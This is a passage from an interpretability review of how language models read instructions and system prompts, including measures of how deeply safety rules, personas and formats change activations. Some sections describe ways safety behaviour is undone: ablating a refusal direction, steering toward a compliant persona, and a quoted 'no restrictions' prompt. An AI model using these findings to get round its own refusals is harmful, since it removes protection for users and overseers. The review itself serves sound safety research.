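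Pola and Balasubramanian also wrote a task about who wanted to go where and another about the first or last letter of a word. They ran all three tasks on instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The flip rate started high and fell to near zero in all nine combinations of task and model, at a depth that varied with both.

To reduce each curve to one number, they fitted a step. Writing $f_\ell$ for the flip rate at layer $\ell$, the fit chooses the break $\tau$ that minimises

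$$\sum_{\ell \le \tau} \left(f_\ell - \bar f_{\le \tau}\right)^2 + \sum_{\ell > \tau} \left(f_\ell - \bar f_{> \tau}\right)^2,$$

where the barred terms are the average flip rates on either side, and each side must contain at least two layers. The onset layer is the last layer before the break.

### Whether the onset marks the start of execution

Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where "reading gives way to doing", meaning that the network has taken in the instruction by then and the layers above carry it out. The flip rates are also consistent with the information having simply moved to another token. Several tokens follow the field name in the prompt, including the words that demand a short answer, and any of them could copy "glyph" in the lower layers. Patching the field name would then stop working even if no later step had used the copy yet.

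The results at the last token fit this explanation reasonably well. In Llama 3.1 8B, swaps there begin to flip answers only some layers after the onset, so for a few layers neither position alone may hold enough to change the answer. The flip rate also peaks lower at the last token than at the key word, which Pola and Balasubramanian interpret as a sign of a weaker, compressed copy. That reading is hard to reconcile with how the network computes the first token of its answer. It uses only the last token's vector, so a swap there after the final layer should flip every answer. The lower peak may instead come from some detail of the set-up, such as extra tokens that the chat template adds after the patched one.

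The model could also have started executing the instruction before the onset. Because the record comes first, the activation at "glyph" may already contain the answer "sigma" when later tokens read it. A variant of the experiment could check this by changing the source record to "fruit: plum" and leaving the base record as "fruit: orange". If inserting the activation at "fruit" made the model answer "orange", the activation must have contained a request that later layers carried out. If the model answered "plum", the activation contained the answer itself.

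Pola and Balasubramanian's two-step tasks don't show whether the onset layer has anything to do with starting the work. In one of these tasks, the model has to find the value of a field and then give that value's first letter. The onset came at about the same depth as in the one-step tasks, and Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that harder procedures don't push the reading of the instruction deeper. But in all of their two-step tasks, the swapped word matters only for the first step, so its information would leave that position at the same layer however much work came afterwards.

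Another problem is that a one-break fit always reports a break, even when the data have none. If the flip rate fell in a straight line from 100% at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to zero at the last, the fit would still report an onset at layer 16, and its two flat segments would account for about three-quarters of the variation. The one-step curves reportedly fall sharply, so their break is probably meaningful. The two-step curves taper, so a single onset layer makes the change look more precisely located than it is.

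The safest interpretation is that the onset layer marks where the network stops needing the original word at its original position.

### Hiding the context from a given layer onward

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) had already tried a method that doesn't depend on matched words. They gave models a prompt such as "Translate from English to French:", five example translations, and a new sentence. They then stopped all later tokens from attending to the examples, or to the examples and the instruction together, from a chosen layer up. This is layer-from context masking. In the attention formula, it adds a term $m_j$ to the score of each earlier token $j$:

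$$m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty, & \text{token } j \text{ is in the hidden context} \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, hidden tokens get no weight. Attention works as usual below the chosen layer, so the model can translate properly only if the new sentence's tokens have already received the necessary information from the hidden tokens in those layers.

When Sia and colleagues hid the context from an early layer onward, translation failed almost completely. As they moved the starting layer up through the middle of the network, quality improved in jumps of more than 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and then levelled off. In LLaMA 7B, the plateau began at about layer 14 of 32 for translation into English and layer 18 for translation into French. It began around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and between layers 15 and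 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. The relative depth at which the plateau began therefore differed between models, even for the same task.

Sia and colleagues tested whether a model stops needing the context simply because its upper layers don't need any earlier text. They hid the entire input, including the sentence to translate, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never matched their normal performance, no matter which layer they started hiding it from. So the upper layers still depended on the sentence after they had stopped depending on the context.

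This is stronger evidence than a swap at one word because it shuts off every context token at once. It also covers replies longer than one token. However, the plateau shows only that the task information has reached tokens outside the context, and Sia and colleagues sensibly call it task recognition. Output tokens can still attend to the context in the lower layers, and once the model has written a few French words, those words can also prompt it to continue in French.

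Much of the models' performance also depended on the examples. With an instruction and no examples, GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored close to zero. When only the examples were hidden, the chat version of LLaMA 7B made better use of the instruction than the base model did, but its plateau began at about the same layers.

### Instruction vectors

If the sentence's tokens get the task from the context, they may get it from a single position. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for such a position in OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers also released versions from successive stages of training. A typical prompt is "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by an adjective. The researchers saved the activation at the instruction's last token, here the full stop. They then ran the model on the adjective alone, preceded by a filler token, and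 replaced the filler's activation with the saved one at one or more layers.

They call these saved activations instruction vectors. An instruction vector can't contain anything about the adjective, because the adjective comes later. If the vector moves the model towards the antonym, the network must have formed a usable summary of the instruction before processing the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this eager processing.

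They measured the effect by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Moving the answer from tenth place to fourth gains 0.15. The largest gains in the 1B models, from patching one or two layers, were of this size or smaller in most cases:

| Task | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
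| Antonym of an adjective | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Comparative form | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Colour of an animal | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Whether an animal can fly | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses, and preference training uses judgements of which response is better. On four BIG-Bench tasks, such as spotting sarcasm, the two fine-tuned 1B models gained at most 0.01. These vectors carry information about the task into a new run, but they fall far short of fully replacing the instruction.

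Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied Gemma 3 models that had to infer a task from examples. Activations at the last colon before the answer could restore the task when inserted into a run without examples, but those at most other formatting tokens could not, even though a linear probe could reliably identify the task from them. So the models already had information about the task, but put it in a transferable form only when they were about to answer.

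The two results don't necessarily conflict. A written instruction has an obvious end, where a summary can be complete, but a list of examples could always continue. The OLMo-2 results are slight evidence for this. The instruction about flying has two sentences, and the second only says to print yes or no. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced routes from each token to the answer, they found more strong routes from the full stop after the first sentence than from the one after the second.

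### Do two layers do more than the sum of each?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that instruction vectors are superadditive. If $f$ is the effect of patching a set of layers, then for layers $i$ and $j$

$$f(\{i,j\}) \ge f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\}).$$

This would matter for every map that tests layers one at a time, because a layer that works only in combination with another would look unimportant. Such an effect would also be unsurprising, because in the original run the full stop keeps collecting information from the instruction's words at every layer. The new run lacks those words, so an activation inserted at layer 3 misses whatever they would have added by layer 7, and a second patch restores it.

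The evidence for superadditivity is weaker than it looks. The inequality also holds when its two sides are equal, and some of the top pairs seem to satisfy it only in that way. On the antonym task in the fine-tuned 1B model, layer 3 alone gained 0.14, and adding layer 14 or 15 did not increase the gain. Reciprocal rank also exaggerates joint effects. Suppose two patches each cut the answer's rank by a factor of ten. If the answer starts at rank 100, either patch alone raises its reciprocal rank by 0.09, while both together bring it to rank 1 and raise its reciprocal rank by 0.99, even though neither patch makes the other more effective.

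Bigoulaeva and colleagues support the claim with t-tests that give p-values around $10^{-200}$. These appear to rest on a slip. For each of 100 items, they scored the inequality as 1 if it held and 0 if it didn't, and the reported t-values are what one gets by comparing such scores with a mean of 50 instead of 0.5. An even split would give

$$t = \frac{0.5 - 50}{0.5025/\sqrt{100}} \approx -985,$$

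which appears repeatedly in the tables. Working backwards in the same way for layers 3 and 7 on the flying task, a pair that the paper singles out, the inequality held for about 39 items in 100 in the fine-tuned model. Layers probably do interact, but these tests don't show that they do so superadditively across all models and tasks.

### Selecting later pathways

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that, in later layers, an instruction vector selects which circuits process the query, and that instruction tuning adds this ability to vectors the base model already forms. A linear probe on these vectors could tell the tasks apart with more than 98% accuracy in both base and fine-tuned models, so the claim is about how the network uses the vectors.

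To support it, they wrote each 1B model's computation on a given input as a sum of many paths from an input token to the output. They followed only the token each head attended to most (in a second version, the top two) and kept the paths that put the right answer among the model's top 100 candidates. For most tasks, the heads active on paths from the end of the instruction were nearly the same in the first two layers and differed in later layers.

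This fits the idea of selection, but path tracing observes the model without changing anything in it. The method is also least stable in the later layers. For the same adjective task, the active heads found by following one token and by following two overlapped by 81–91% in the first two layers but only 24–48% in the last two. Some of the apparent divergence between tasks could therefore come from the tracing. A direct test would be to swap one task's instruction vector for another's and check whether the later heads change to match.

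The claim about instruction tuning has a similar weakness. On all four tasks in the table, the base model's vectors raised the right answer's rank at least as much as the fine-tuned models' vectors did. This counts against the idea that only tuned models can use the vectors, though it isn't conclusive because the starting ranks may differ.

### Which attention heads carry the task

Attention moves the information, so another approach is to look for the attention heads that do it. Most of this work began with tasks that a model infers from examples. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping from inputs to labels. Models did reasonably well through recognition alone, but only learning improved with larger models and more examples.

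Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced the two abilities to separate attention heads. Each possible label, such as "positive" or "negative", has a vector that the network uses to score it as output, and together these vectors span a small subspace. A head's task-recognition score is the length of the part of its output $a$ that lies in that subspace,

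$$\left\| \text{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}} \, a \right\|_2,$$

where $\mathbb{Y}$ is the set of labels. A high score means that the head pushes the network towards answering with some label of the right kind. Task-learning heads push towards the correct label within that set.

Many recognition heads are also induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning.

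Written instructions seem to use partly different heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city" with lists of example pairs, across about 50 simple tasks. They used function vectors, which combine the outputs of the heads that matter most for a task. For each head, they took its average output $\bar a$ on prompts that specify the task and inserted it into an uninformative prompt $\tilde p$. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

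$$p(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \tilde p).$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads. In the best models, adding an instruction's function vector about a third of the way up the network raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. This shows that later layers can use the vector, but not that the network normally finishes building it by that depth.

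The top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction heads also had lower scores, which suggests that more heads contribute to the effect. Adding both function vectors usually helped more than adding one, though in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much as adding both.

Training on instructions appears to build much of this mechanism. In OLMo-2 7B, instruction function vectors worked better after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Preference training improved them further, and a final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. These results are stronger evidence for a role for instruction tuning than the path tracing in the 1B models. By contrast, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that many of the function-vector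 heads for examples were induction heads earlier in training.

However, lists of important heads are less definite than they appear. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every head in four Llama 3 models an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and tuned the gates to each task, with ten random starts. In at least one run, 84% of heads helped or hindered a task. On the tasks about syntax and common sense, fewer than 5% of heads in most models helped in every run. So many different sets of heads were sufficient for a task, and a head's importance depended on which others were active. This is much stronger evidence of interaction than the rank gains in OLMo-2. Nam and colleagues could also suppress instruction following without disrupting learning from examples, and vice versa, in agreement with Davidson and colleagues.

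### Where the instruction is processed and where it passes through

A head can be essential for carrying an instruction without doing any of the work of interpreting it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, separated these roles by moving weights instead of activations. They took a base model and its instruction-tuned version, gave both the same instruction, and copied the weights of one component $c$ from the tuned model into the base model. They then measured how far the base model's activation moved towards a direction associated with the instruction. With $F$ for similarity to that direction, the score is the average share of the gap that the transplant closes:

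$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned},\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}{F(\text{tuned},\, x) - F(\text{base},\, x)}\right].$$

When Llama 3.2 3B was instructed to write in English capitals, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed to neurons in the feed-forward parts of early layers. Disabling a few of the middle heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. The heads seem to gather and route a signal that the early neurons produce. Neurons in the later layers had a large effect on turning that signal into text.

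No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small set of them caused an abrupt collapse. Testing components one at a time would largely miss this collective effect.

These experiments resemble the use of a system prompt more closely than the one-word tasks do, because the instruction has to hold throughout an open-ended reply. They suggest that the model interprets, routes and carries out the instruction at overlapping depths, and carries out much of it in the later layers. But Sun and colleagues could study only six types of instruction, because the method found no strong enough direction for the others in the benchmark. Weight patching also finds only what training changed, so it would miss any part of the process already present in the base model.

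### From bare instructions to system prompts

None of these studies describes putting its instruction in a system prompt. Several used plain text with markers such as "Q:" and "A:" instead of role tags, and none examined how a model handles two conflicting instructions. Most put the instruction before the text it applies to, as in a system prompt, but Pola and Balasubramanian did not.

A system prompt often contains many rules, and a closing tag and the opening tag of the user's message separate it from the first question. A model could collect information about the rules at those tags, much as OLMo-2 seems to do at the full stop. The two-sentence instruction about flying suggests that a model may also keep a separate summary for each rule. If so, patching only the last token of the system prompt would miss most of those summaries.

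Layer-from context masking would be a good way to test whether the depth at which a model reads an instruction changes as a conversation grows, since it needs no matched words and works for long replies. A researcher could hide one rule at a time from a given layer upward, repeat this for each layer, and check whether the model still followed the rule, first in a short exchange and then after twenty turns. If the model still followed "Answer in JSON" with the rule hidden from layer 20 upward in the short exchange but not in the long one, it would have to be reading the rule again in its upper layers as the conversation grew.

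## How deeply different kinds of system prompt change a model's processing

Once information from a system prompt has reached the user's question, it may change much of the network's processing there or very little. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured this in 17 open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 100 questions with each of 20 system prompts and with no system prompt. On average, personas and output formats changed the geometry of the activations in about half the layers, while safety rules changed it in fewer than a tenth.

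Usama and Chang conclude that models detect safety instructions but don't deeply act on them. The difference between the categories of system prompt is probably real, but the conclusion about safety doesn't follow from it. Their similarity score can't detect one of the simplest ways a system prompt could affect a model, and their questions seem to have included nothing that the safety rules would require a model to refuse.

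### Comparing the same question with and without a prompt

For one question at one layer, the activations of the input tokens form a matrix with one row per token. Call it $X$ for the run without a system prompt and $Y$ for the run with one. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred matrices $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$, and Centred Kernel Alignment (CKA) is then

$$\text{CKA}(\bar X, \bar Y) = \frac{\|\bar Y^\top \bar X\|_F^2}{\|\bar X^\top \bar X\|_F \, \|\bar Y^\top \bar Y\|_F},$$

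where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score compares how the tokens lie relative to one another in the two runs. It is 1 if the arrangement is the same apart from a rotation or a uniform rescaling, and lower the more the arrangements differ.

Usama and Chang averaged this score over the 100 questions and counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. The penetration depth of a system prompt $s$, compared with no prompt $s_0$, is the share of the $L$ layers that it changes:

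$$\text{Pen}(s) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\left[\overline{\text{CKA}}^{(\ell)}(s, s_0) < 0.95\right].$$

To justify the threshold, they compared activations under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They put 0.95 about 300 standard deviations below that average, but the correct figure is $(0.997 - 0.95)/0.003$, or about 16. That is still far outside the noise, so the error does not undermine the threshold.

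The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. The highest penetration in any of the 14 smaller models is 54.5% at a threshold of 0.90 and 81.8% at 0.99, although the ranking of the models hardly changes. CKA also tends to be inflated when there are few tokens and thousands of numbers per token, as with a short question. Usama and Chang cite work that corrects this bias but give the uncorrected formula. The penetration figures are therefore more useful for comparing prompts than as literal shares of the network.

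### Personas, formats and safety rules

Each of the five categories contained four prompts. These are the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Category | Example | Average penetration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor who replies in iambic pentameter | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Format | Bullet points only, never paragraphs | 44.5% | 14.2 |
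| Domain | A physics professor at MIT | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | Always refuse requests about violence, hacking or illegal activities | 7.3% | 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% | 9.7 |

The gap between personas and safety rules persists in larger models, with 81.5% for personas against 9.1% for safety rules in Llama 3.1 70B, and 33.0% against 5.1% in Qwen 2.5 72B.

The labels are a little misleading, though, because all four domain prompts also assign an identity (a cardiologist, a constitutional lawyer, a physicist and a French chef), yet they penetrate only half as far as the personas. Three of the four persona prompts add an explicit demand about the reply, such as writing only code. So the identity itself doesn't seem to be what changes so many layers. Usama and Chang suggest that penetration grows with the distance between the requested style and the model's usual one. The individual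 personas fit this fairly well, with the Shakespearean actor at 61.2%, the Python programmer at 54.5%, a grumpy old man at 47.8% and a kindergarten teacher at 36.2%.

Length doesn't explain the difference between personas and safety rules, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average (15.0 tokens against 13.8). A broader test found no significant correlation between length and penetration (correlation 0.40, p = 0.505), but those values correspond to only five data points, presumably the five categories, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect of length.

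### Differences between models

Penetration varied even more between models than between categories, and model size alone was a poor guide to it. It ranged from 3.6% (one of 28 layers) in Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 68.8% (22 of 32 layers) in OLMo-2 7B. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose to 18.8% at 14 billion parameters and then levelled off at about 20%. The Llama figures rose from 35.7% at 3 billion parameters to 64.2% at 70 billion, but the 8-billion-parameter model between them was Nemotron-Nano, which was trained differently. In Gemma 2, penetration was about 45% at both 2 and 9 billion parameters.

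The model figures also measure something slightly different from the category figures. According to the paper's methods, a model's overall penetration is the average over its 20 prompts. The mean over the 14 smaller models should then equal the mean of the five category figures, 26.6%, but it is 33.3%. The researchers apparently averaged CKA over the prompts before counting layers, which gives a few disruptive prompts more influence. If four personas each lower CKA to 0.80 at some layer and the other 16 prompts leave it at 0.98, the average is 0.944, and the layer counts as changed even though those 16 prompts barely affected it.

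Usama and Chang also looked for the layer with the steepest drop in CKA, which they call the integration point. It falls within the first 6% of the network in Mistral 7B and InternLM 2.5 7B, and within the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo-2 and the smaller Qwen models. At least in OLMo-2, the prompt must start to matter before the integration point, because most of that model's layers fell below 0.95 before the last two. The final layers turn activations into a prediction of the next token, so a sharp drop there may partly reflect different predictions.

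Models with deeper penetration also varied their replies more from prompt to prompt. The rank correlation between penetration depth and a measure of this variation, based on overlap in wording, was 0.76 across all 17 models and 0.65 when the researchers left out the format prompts in the smaller models. But we can't conclude from a comparison between models that a prompt with shallow penetration has little effect on behaviour within one model. The measure also doesn't capture whether a reply was appropriate, and a refusal and a helpful answer can share much of their wording.

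### What centring removes

The main limit of CKA comes from the step in which it subtracts the column averages. Suppose a question has three tokens, each with an activation of just two numbers, and a system prompt adds $(5, 5)$ to all three:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 5 \\ 5 & 6 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $X$ average zero and those of $Y$ average 5. Subtracting the averages therefore leaves $\bar Y = \bar X = X$, and

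$$\bar X^\top \bar X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 1.$$

Every activation has moved by at least five times its original length, but CKA is still 1. If the prompt had added $(5, 5)$ to only the first token, CKA would have fallen to 0.61.

The same happens with any number of tokens and any vector $v$. Adding $v$ to every row raises the column averages by $v$, and centring then subtracts it. Steering makes this kind of change when it adds one vector at every token. Even a vector strong enough to turn every answer into a refusal would leave CKA at 1 in the layer where a researcher added it. Later layers might then convert the shift into differences between tokens, which CKA can detect.

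A real system prompt won't add precisely the same vector to every token, but attention makes something close to it quite plausible. Take the formula for a single attention head and add up what token $i$ receives from all the tokens of the system prompt, $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Only the attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the receiving token, so if the question's tokens attend to the system prompt with roughly the same weights, they all receive roughly the same vector from it.

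Usama and Chang prove a bound on how far CKA can fall, but it doesn't help here. To leading order,

$$1 - \text{CKA} \le \frac{2\,\|E\|_F^2}{\|\bar X^\top \bar X\|_F},$$

where $E$ is the difference between the two centred matrices. A uniform shift makes $E$ zero. The square also means that a small change specific to some tokens barely registers, since halving $E$ cuts the bound to a quarter. They present this as robustness against noise, which it is, but an instruction could also work through a small change in the right direction.

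As a check, the researchers compared CKA with two other measures. It agreed almost perfectly with Procrustes distance, which also compares arrangements, but hardly at all with cosine similarity between the raw activations (correlation 0.03). They expected the low correlation because cosine similarity ignores how tokens relate to one another. But cosine similarity does respond to a uniform shift, which centring removes from CKA, so the disagreement might partly reflect such a shift. The cosine scores for the safety prompts are worth examining separately.

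### Opposite instructions with the same profile

One of the four safety prompts lifts all restrictions: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Usama and Chang plotted CKA layer by layer for this prompt and for the three restrictive ones. The two profiles had an average correlation of 0.997, and the researchers conclude that the opposite instructions engage identical pathways.

A CKA profile shows how much the arrangement of tokens changes at each layer, but not in which direction. In the three-token example, adding $(5, 5)$ and adding $(-5, -5)$ both give a CKA of 1. When the change $E$ differs between tokens, the leading term depends on the square of $E$, so small changes $E$ and $-E$ give almost the same score. Two prompts could therefore have matching profiles even if one pushes every layer towards refusal and the other pushes every layer away from it.

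It is also unclear whether a correlation of 0.997 is unusually high. Both kinds of prompt add a system message that the baseline lacks, and this alone may give the profiles a common shape. If the profile for a prompt like "You are an AI." also had a correlation of 0.99 with the restrictive ones, the match would not be evidence of anything specific to safety. A more direct test would compute CKA between the restrictive and permissive runs, preferably along with a measure that keeps the uniform part of the change.

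The permissive prompt also counts towards the 7.3% average for safety. Leaving it out would probably change little, because all four prompts scored low.

### Whether models act on safety rules

The claim that safety prompts are "seen" rests on linear probes. Usama and Chang trained a classifier at each layer to predict a system prompt's category from the difference between the activations with and without the prompt. In the 14 smaller models, accuracy was above 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing. The training and test data appear to come from the same 19 prompts, and Usama and Chang report no test on new ones. The probes may have learned to recognise individual prompts rather than a general category such as "safety rule".

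A probe that works on new questions shows that a given prompt leaves a similar trace in the activations whatever the question. If the trace is also similar from token to token, it is a uniform shift, which CKA removes when it centres the activations. We would therefore expect a roughly constant vector to produce both high probe accuracy and high CKA, whether or not the network uses that vector.

A more basic problem is the choice of test questions. The paper describes them as domain-general, covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following, but doesn't list them. Nothing in the description suggests that any of them called for a refusal. A Shakespearean persona should change the answer to every such question, whereas a rule against helping with hacking should change almost none, so low penetration on harmless questions is what a well-behaved safety rule should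 produce. To test whether the low penetration is due to the rule being about safety or only to its being conditional, one could give the model a conditional persona, such as "If the user writes in French, reply in Shakespearean verse", and ask it questions in English. If penetration were also low there, the effect would not be specific to safety rules.

Safety prompts do have clear effects when a request contains something to refuse. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests with matched wording. Llama 2's official safety prompt reduced the share of harmful requests that Orca-2 complied with from 54% to 2%. The same prompt raised the share of harmless requests that Llama 2 refused from 4% to 21%.

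Zheng and colleagues also examined the last input token at the top layer. Harmful and harmless requests were already easy to tell apart there without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both kinds of request in similar directions, usually towards refusal, and didn't noticeably separate them further. This resembles the change that CKA misses, but only suggestively, because the researchers compared one token across many requests, while CKA compares many tokens within one request.

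Newer models behave in much the same way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. Signal detection theory turns these into two numbers,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

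where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates unsafe from safe requests better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily. If a system prompt raises $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ by the same amount $b$, then $d'$ stays the same and $c$ falls by $b$.

Prompts that told the model to refuse unsafe requests gave an average $c$ of 0.302, compared with 0.553 for prompts that told it to answer directly where possible. All 13 models had a lower $c$ with the refusal prompts. The type of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on $d'$. More precisely worded prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably improve their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, the drop in $c$ would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about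 4% to 7%. The evidence is more limited for the three proprietary models, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

A safety prompt does little to improve a model's recognition of harm, but that doesn't mean the model fails to act on the prompt.

Usama and Chang's causal test can't settle the matter either, because it used only ten requests for Python code. They took the five layers with the lowest CKA and replaced their activations with those from a run without the system prompt, then did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the low-CKA layers had a larger effect on the share of output lines that looked like code. In the three largest models, the effect was more than 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers. This is decent evidence that the low-CKA layers carry a prompt's effect on code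 formatting, but the test didn't measure safety behaviour.

Depth may also explain part of the result. Replacing activations near the top of the network removes nearly all of the system prompt's effect on those tokens, but if the replacement is near the bottom, later layers can attend to the prompt again. If the low-CKA layers tend to be higher up, replacing them would have a larger effect for that reason alone. A fairer control would match the two sets of layers by depth.

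### Where personas appear

Studies that looked for personas without using CKA got different answers depending on what they measured. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three models statements that did or didn't fit a personality trait, ethical theory or political view, such as "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" for extraversion. They looked for the directions along which activations varied most at the last token of each statement. Large differences between personas appeared only in the final third of the layers, and in Llama 3 8B they were clearest in the last layer.

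The models in that study read about a persona but were not told to adopt it. The method also favours whatever causes the most variation, so a persona could be present in earlier layers without standing out. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on models told to respond with a given personality, and found that the information about personality the probes could read rose quickly in roughly layers 5 to 12 and then levelled off.

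A third approach is to find the layer after which the direction that represents a persona stops changing. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that persona vectors stayed similar from attention layer 14 of 32 to the end in Llama 3.1 8B, and from layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama, the activations as a whole showed no comparable transition at those layers, so the change seems specific to the persona.

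These results are compatible. A persona can become readable in the first half of the network, settle into a stable direction around the middle or somewhat later, and dominate the activations only near the top. Danilov and colleagues attribute the growing gap between personas and the default assistant partly to features for being immersed in a role and partly to content specific to each persona. These effects at different depths fit with the finding that persona prompts change CKA in so many layers. Any single layer given as the persona's location would depend mostly on how it was measured.

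### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Usama and Chang explain the low score of safety prompts by arguing that refusal needs only a change along a single direction near the output. They cite *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 chat models. For each model, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the activations largely stopped the models refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

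However, the researchers took the direction from layers between 26% and 78% of the way up, so not all of them were near the output. Arditi and colleagues also found that Llama 2's safety system prompt still limited harmful replies after they removed the direction. At least in that model, the system prompt seems to have also influenced the reply in another way.

Later work separates recognising that a request is harmful from refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they clustered by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with the harmless ones.

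To test whether the two directions have different functions, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question about whether they could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", which they take to mean that the model's judgement hadn't changed. The first result is persuasive. The second is weaker because the refusal direction promotes words typical of refusals, including "No", so the model might have given that answer even if its judgement had changed. In reply to a question on LessWrong, the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mediate refusal in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly.

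*HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and differ most between layers 20 and 28. Someone measuring at layer 12 could easily mistake one for the other.

Several studies find that the end of the prompt matters for refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features linked to refusal are most active on the closing tokens of the chat template. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined the token where the template ends and the model's answer begins. Activations there varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. At tokens within the text, the number was more than 33 in the three models for which the paper reports it.

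Reblitz-Richardson then patched successively larger parts of OLMo-3 7B's moral representations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. The effect on moral judgements kept growing as the patch widened, but the effect on refusals levelled off at the size that a single harm direction could produce. Refusal in this model therefore seems to draw on a narrow signal of harm rather than on all its moral representations. The full causal test covers only OLMo-3, and a simpler version suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B draws on broader moral content.

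The refusal direction in OLMo-3 also lies among the 10% of dimensions with the least variance. This affects how penetration depth should be interpreted, because CKA gives most weight to directions in which the tokens differ a lot and pools all the tokens it covers. A safety rule that acted through a low-variance direction at one or two closing tokens could determine whether the model answers or refuses while CKA stayed above 0.95.

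Personas and refusal can also interact. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two models towards a compliant persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%, though more than half of the replies were incoherent or only partly harmful. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals almost completely, and they concluded that personas control refusal at a late stage, when the model expresses it. But they had also added the persona vector at layer 20, so removing it there simply undoes the intervention. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because nothing had been added yet.

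Their geometric result doesn't depend on that choice. At layer 20, the cosine between the compliant persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. So a persona and a safety rule can both be active in the same layer while changing mostly different aspects of the activations.

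## Where a conflict between system and user instructions is decided
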